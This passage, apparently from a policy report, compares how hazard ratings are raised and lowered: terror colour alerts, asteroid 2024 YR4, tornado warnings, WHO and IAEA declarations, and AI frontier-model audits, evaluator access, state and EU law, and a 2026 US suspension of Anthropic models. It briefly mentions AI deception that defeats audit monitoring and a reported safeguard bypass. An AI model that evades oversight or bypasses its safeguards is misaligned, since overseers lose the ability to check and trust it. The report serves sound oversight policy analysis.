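People were angry, but the losses were uneven. The economists Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer (1990) found that the hazard notices had reduced investment but not the number of visitors, and that homeowners believed their houses had lost value. They studied economic effects and perceptions of risk, but not whether residents would believe the Survey's next notice.

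From 2002 to 2011, the US federal government rated the threat of terrorism by colour, from green to red. It raised the national level from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003 and lowered it within about a month each time, usually with little explanation. The level never fell to green or blue, the two lowest. No one outside government could tell whether an attack had been prevented or had never been likely.

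People could easily suspect that the level was inflated because a politically appointed official set it. The sociologist Robb Willer found in 2004 that approval of President George W. Bush tended to rise after terror warnings. Tom Ridge, who had run the system, wrote in 2009 that colleagues had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 election and that he had wondered whether their reason was political. The level was not raised. A government task force concluded in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst lacked confidence in it. Its conclusion was a judgement, not a measurement of trust before and after each downgrade. The government abolished the colours in 2011. In *Underestimating terrorism threat*, De Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz argue from psychological theory that such alerts can also fail by making people unrealistically optimistic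 about the risk.

**Asteroid 2024 YR4, 2025.** In a review for NASA, Borzych judged the communication a success. The agencies had published the probability throughout and had said it would probably rise before dropping to zero, so the downgrade matched their forecast. But the review relied on specialists and their emails, and no published survey appears to have measured public trust in the centres before and after. The asteroid was also an easy test. People had little reason to be angry when the rating fell, because nobody had evacuated, cancelled a holiday or lost a sale.

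In each case that went badly, the rating was lowered, but the public had also made sacrifices because of the high rating, heard too little about why it rose and fell, or both. This is consistent with the experiments on probabilities, but four cases chosen because they are famous cannot show which factor mattered most.

### Does it matter who lowers the rating?

All the tornado studies are about the National Weather Service, which does not create the hazard it rates. They cannot show how people respond when a nuclear operator or an AI developer raises a rating and then lowers it.

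There is a good theoretical reason to expect a difference. Suppose people see a 20% chance that a hazard is still serious when the rater lowers its rating. An outsider would lower the rating for 90% of hazards that had become safe, but also, by mistake, for 5% of those that were still serious. An owner would do so for 90% and 50%, because a lower rating saves it money. After the outsider's downgrade, the chance that the hazard is still serious falls to:

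(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4%

After the owner's downgrade, the same calculation gives 12%, about nine times as high. The public should therefore find an owner's upgrades more convincing than its downgrades, unless the owner gains from a high rating.

No one knows whether people reason this way about hazard ratings. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen people the same downgrade, telling half that it came from the owner and half that it came from an outsider. They would then need to measure how each group responded to a new warning, because people might doubt an owner's downgrade and still take the owner's next warning seriously.

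The nearest example is Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State. Seattle's public utility owns the dam and runs the sirens that would warn the town if the dam failed. The sirens have gone off by mistake several times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that nobody else is coming. One resident told the magazine that at the next alarm she would wait to find out whether it was real. This looks like a strong cry-wolf effect where the dam's owner controls the warnings, but there is no similar town with independently run sirens to compare it with, and people would probably lose patience with repeated malfunctions whoever ran the sirens.

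### What the fear does to raters

Raters may not expect the public to forgive downgrades, even if it forgives most of them. In the threshold model, an outside rater that is harmed equally by false alarms and missed events declares a hazard when the probability reaches 50%. If the rater comes to believe that false alarms harm it three times as much as missed events, its threshold rises to 75%, whether or not the public has become less tolerant.

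American tornado forecasters put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms after a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. The warnings had been early and accurate, but later research suggested that frequent false alarms might have made residents slow to respond. Since 2012 the false-alarm rate has fallen, but forecasters have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice of them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* explains that their skill had not changed but that they were using "a higher threshold for warning".

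Warning less often to reduce false alarms probably does not save lives overall. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties by about the same amount, so the service could not expect to reduce deaths by trading one for the other. In the frost experiment, raising the threshold from 20% to 40% cut the share of false alarms only from 64% to 53%, but increased the number of missed freezes from 2 to 11.

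Embarrassment can also improve a rater's work. The false alarm over the asteroid 1997 XF11 embarrassed astronomers and led them to check each other's results instead of waiting for higher probabilities.

Many commentators believe that the backlash over influenza made WHO slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. The timing is consistent with this, since Margaret Chan was Director-General in both 2009 and 2014 and had faced the accusations of exaggeration. WHO also held back from declaring an emergency over MERS from 2013.

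The direct evidence shows that WHO officials had other worries. In internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015, they feared that declaring an emergency over Ebola would anger the affected African countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO had also cut its budget and lost experienced outbreak staff since 2009, which would have slowed its response whatever its leaders felt about influenza. It declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, three months before it did so over Ebola, which suggests that it was not afraid of every declaration. Polio carried less risk of embarrassment, though, because nobody could accuse WHO of inventing the danger. The memory of 2009 may well have added to the caution over Ebola, but no published document shows that it was the deciding factor.

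## What arrangements could make ratings both prompt and trusted?

Most reforms since Fukushima have given outsiders more power to examine and comment on hazards, but the owner or the existing authority still declares the level. The main exception came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models that the company had judged safe enough to use. The government acted quickly but published neither its evidence nor its criteria, so the public could not tell whether it was right.

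In the most promising arrangement, whoever has the data issues an early provisional rating, an outsider with the same data publishes a second opinion, and someone decides the consequences separately. Nobody has tested the whole combination, but there is some evidence for each part.

### The IAEA's own analysis of nuclear accidents

During the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's job was to pass on what Japan told it. Dalton (2012), in *INES ‘Did Not Play Its Part’ In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*, reports that Denis Flory, then the agency's deputy director-general, said in a speech that giving an independent view of the accident had been the agency's hardest task. According to PreventionWeb, Elena Buglova, the head of its emergency centre, later said that its mandate had not included forecasting the accident or assessing its possible consequences for member states.

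Under an action plan that member states endorsed in September 2011, the IAEA must now give governments and the public its own analysis of a nuclear emergency and a forecast of how it might develop. The IAEA's *Workshop on Assessment and Prognosis During a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* adds that member states extended this role in 2013 to all nuclear and radiological emergencies. The agency has since built software to judge the state of a damaged reactor and estimate radiation doses.

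The plan did not let the IAEA set the INES level; the country where the accident happens still does that. The agency also depends heavily on that country's data, and slides from the IAEA (2019) show that it reviews its assessment with the country. The review can catch mistakes, but it also gives a worried government a chance to delay or soften bad news.

The new role might have shortened the delay at Fukushima. By 24 March 2011, IAEA analysts could have used the NSC's iodine figures to report a release in the range of level 6 or 7. No accident of that size has tested the arrangement since.

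The agency changed less about provisional ratings. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) includes an annex, based on lessons from Fukushima, about using the scale while a severe accident is still developing. The guidance kept the principle that INES rates only past events. The scale is also still voluntary, so no state faces a binding deadline for a provisional rating. A deadline would be little burden if the rater could meet it by publishing a range of possible levels and the date of its next decision, neither of which NISA published in March 2011.

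### Health emergencies: a higher level, but no lower one

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them in time. States that rejected them remain under the older text. The United States rejected them in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, and left WHO in January 2026. Other states, including Italy and Israel, also rejected them.

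The new "pandemic emergency" ranks above the PHEIC, so it does little to prevent delays like those in West Africa and the Congo, where WHO was slow to declare even a PHEIC. A level below the PHEIC would address such delays more directly. In 2022 the United States proposed one, an "intermediate public health alert" for events that did not qualify as a PHEIC, but negotiators left it out of the final text.

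In the threshold model, adding a middle level can bring the first warning sooner but delay the full declaration. Suppose an alert costs $2 million and prevents half of the $1,000 million of harm, while a full declaration costs another $18 million and prevents the rest. An owner that bears a tenth of the harm would save $50 million if the alert prevented its half, so it would issue the alert at a probability of 4% (2/50). That comes on day 3, two days sooner than the declaration in the earlier example. The full declaration would save the owner only another $50 million, so the owner would wait for a probability of 36% (18/50), which comes on day 6, a day later than before. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the alert actually prevents.

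Another proposal is to compensate countries that report outbreaks. In the example based on Laxminarayan and Malani's model, sanctions cost the country $100 million more than medical help was worth, so a payment of slightly more than $100 million would make reporting worthwhile. The subsidised meningitis vaccine in Africa is the best evidence that rewards increase reporting. The amended treaty sets up a mechanism to help finance disease surveillance and response in poorer countries, but it does not compensate them for lost trade.

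A payment also has to reward early reporting. In 2017 the World Bank began an insurance scheme that paid poor countries when an outbreak passed fixed limits, including numbers of deaths. Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the scheme paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but its conditions were not met until two months after WHO declared an emergency. The scheme gave governments no reward for reporting early, and the Bank closed it in 2021.

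### Auditing AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use confidential information to check AI developers' safety claims. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a favourable finding about one product can be correct and still mislead about the company's overall risk. For example, an auditor who tested only the version Anthropic sold to customers could have found the weapons filters working and missed the contractor platforms where they were off.

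The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels rate the audit, not the hazard. At higher levels, the auditor takes less of what the company says on trust.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
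| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; decision records; interviews across the company | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, staff and relevant records; continuous monitoring | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

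Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 was not yet feasible. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic resembled level 2 in its length, interviews and use of internal data, but covered only one question.

Two of the proposed rules address problems with self-assigned ratings. Under the first, an audit's conclusions would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true, for example because the company gave a model new tools. Under the second, the auditor would assume the worst if a company withheld information without a good reason. The second rule applies Grossman's argument about the seller's closed box, and it may work better with auditors than with the public, because an auditor knows which documents to ask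 for.

Auditors could still come to depend on their clients. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a separate body, modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But they would require independent funding only from level 3 upwards, so at the levels they recommend now, a developer could still pay its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could gain from more auditing.

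### How much access is enough?

An evaluator with too little access or time can miss a dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that deeper access would also reduce false alarms, because evaluators could repeat tests that gave surprising results and learn how the model works.

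Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At AL1, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial technical information, and suits a model with a significant jump in ability. At AL3, evaluators can examine the whole model and retrain it, which might be appropriate when the release decision depends on their results.

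Security is the strongest objection. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal details of its design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also pass one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think that supervised rooms, limited accounts and secure computing systems can probably control these risks. But the computing systems are less mature than the legal and physical safeguards. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models not in commercial use.

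More access also takes more time. A developer has to assign staff to help the evaluators, and a thorough review can take more than 20 working days. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, so a review of that length would have had to start almost immediately to finish in time. A developer could avoid some of the delay by giving evaluators access during development.

### What the law requires

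The code of practice under the EU's AI Act has the strictest of the main rules on outside evaluation. Companies that sign it must generally have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Few experts are available, so the second exception could matter a great deal.

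The code requires "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. It mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to their three levels, though this interpretation is not official. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

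California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a new frontier model. They must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to use any. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

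New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the California law but shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers. Neither law requires outside audits.

Both state laws require developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks. That makes a promise more believable, but it also makes a precise promise riskier for the developer than a vague one. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because OpenAI's framework was specific enough for an outsider to allege a breach. A developer worried about fines could avoid such disputes by promising less.

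### The US government steps in

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

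The dispute was about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had reportedly found. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

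Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders objected to the order. A neutral evaluator could have investigated the central question by trying the same technique on Fable 5 and its competitors.

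The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for future models. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls but set no criteria for doing so, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on export control rules, which let it impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. The government had never before used such controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

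The order also affected OpenAI, which two weeks later limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after Anthropic's experience such requests were voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, reached much the same conclusion. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that by early November the White House had declined to release key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

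The government was not a neutral rater, even though it did not own the models. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but an outsider that treats similar hazards differently without explaining why gives people good reason to suspect its motives.

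Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a dedicated review agency. Critics expect industry to capture such an agency or politicians to misuse it, but the article argues that the present system is even more exposed to both. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A temporary order could preserve most of the speed, especially if it lapsed automatically unless the government published its reasons, much as WHO's recommendations lapse after three months.

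### One rater or several?

Adding raters can make declarations faster or slower, depending on how many have to agree. Suppose each of three raters recognises 80% of real hazards and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Who must agree before a declaration | Real hazards declared | Harmless cases declared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99% | 27% |
| At least two | 90% | 3% |
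| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Letting any one rater raise the alarm makes sense when a missed event does far more harm than a false alarm. Requiring all three to agree would miss nearly half of the real hazards. In practice, extra raters help less than the table suggests, because they often share data, as the asteroid centres do, and so make the same mistakes.

### Automatic triggers or judgement?

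A trigger that acts automatically at a fixed threshold stops a rater from finding reasons to wait. This works well for asteroids, because a 1% chance of impact means the same thing at every centre. But a fixed threshold can fail badly when an outbreak takes an unexpected form, as the World Bank's pandemic insurance showed. Thresholds for AI tests have a similar weakness, because a score that signalled danger last year may be routine now.

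One compromise is to make the review automatic but leave the rating to judgement. Once a test score or number of cases reached a set threshold, the rater would have to publish a decision, with reasons, by a fixed date. This could have shortened the wait for the first committee meeting on Ebola in 2014. The drawback would be more meetings about events that turn out to be minor.

### Should the level decide the consequences?

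Tying obligations to a rating level makes the obligations harder to avoid but gives the owner a reason to choose a lower level, as the German banks did. Separating obligations from ratings removes some of that pressure. In 2011, for example, Japan did not have to wait for a higher INES rating before evacuating people.

Separating the rating from the response doesn't remove all the pressure, since other countries can still close their borders after a PHEIC whatever WHO advises. It can also leave a high rating with no effect. If a developer declares its model dangerous and then decides for itself how to respond, the public gets an honest warning but not necessarily any protection. It would be safer to attach a few light duties to the rating, such as notifying the government and giving evaluators access, and to have someone other than the developer decide on more burdensome ones.

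### Should raters disagree in public?

Private discussion helps raters find mistakes before those mistakes alarm anyone, as the false alarm over 1997 XF11 showed. It can also hide a disagreement that the public needs to know about, as when NSC members reportedly thought in March 2011 that Fukushima was already a level 7.

The asteroid centres compared their methods first and then each published its own probability, which is a workable compromise. AI evaluators would sometimes have to leave out details, such as a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. They could still publish the level they would have chosen, their confidence in it and whether the developer removed anything important, as METR did in part in November 2026.
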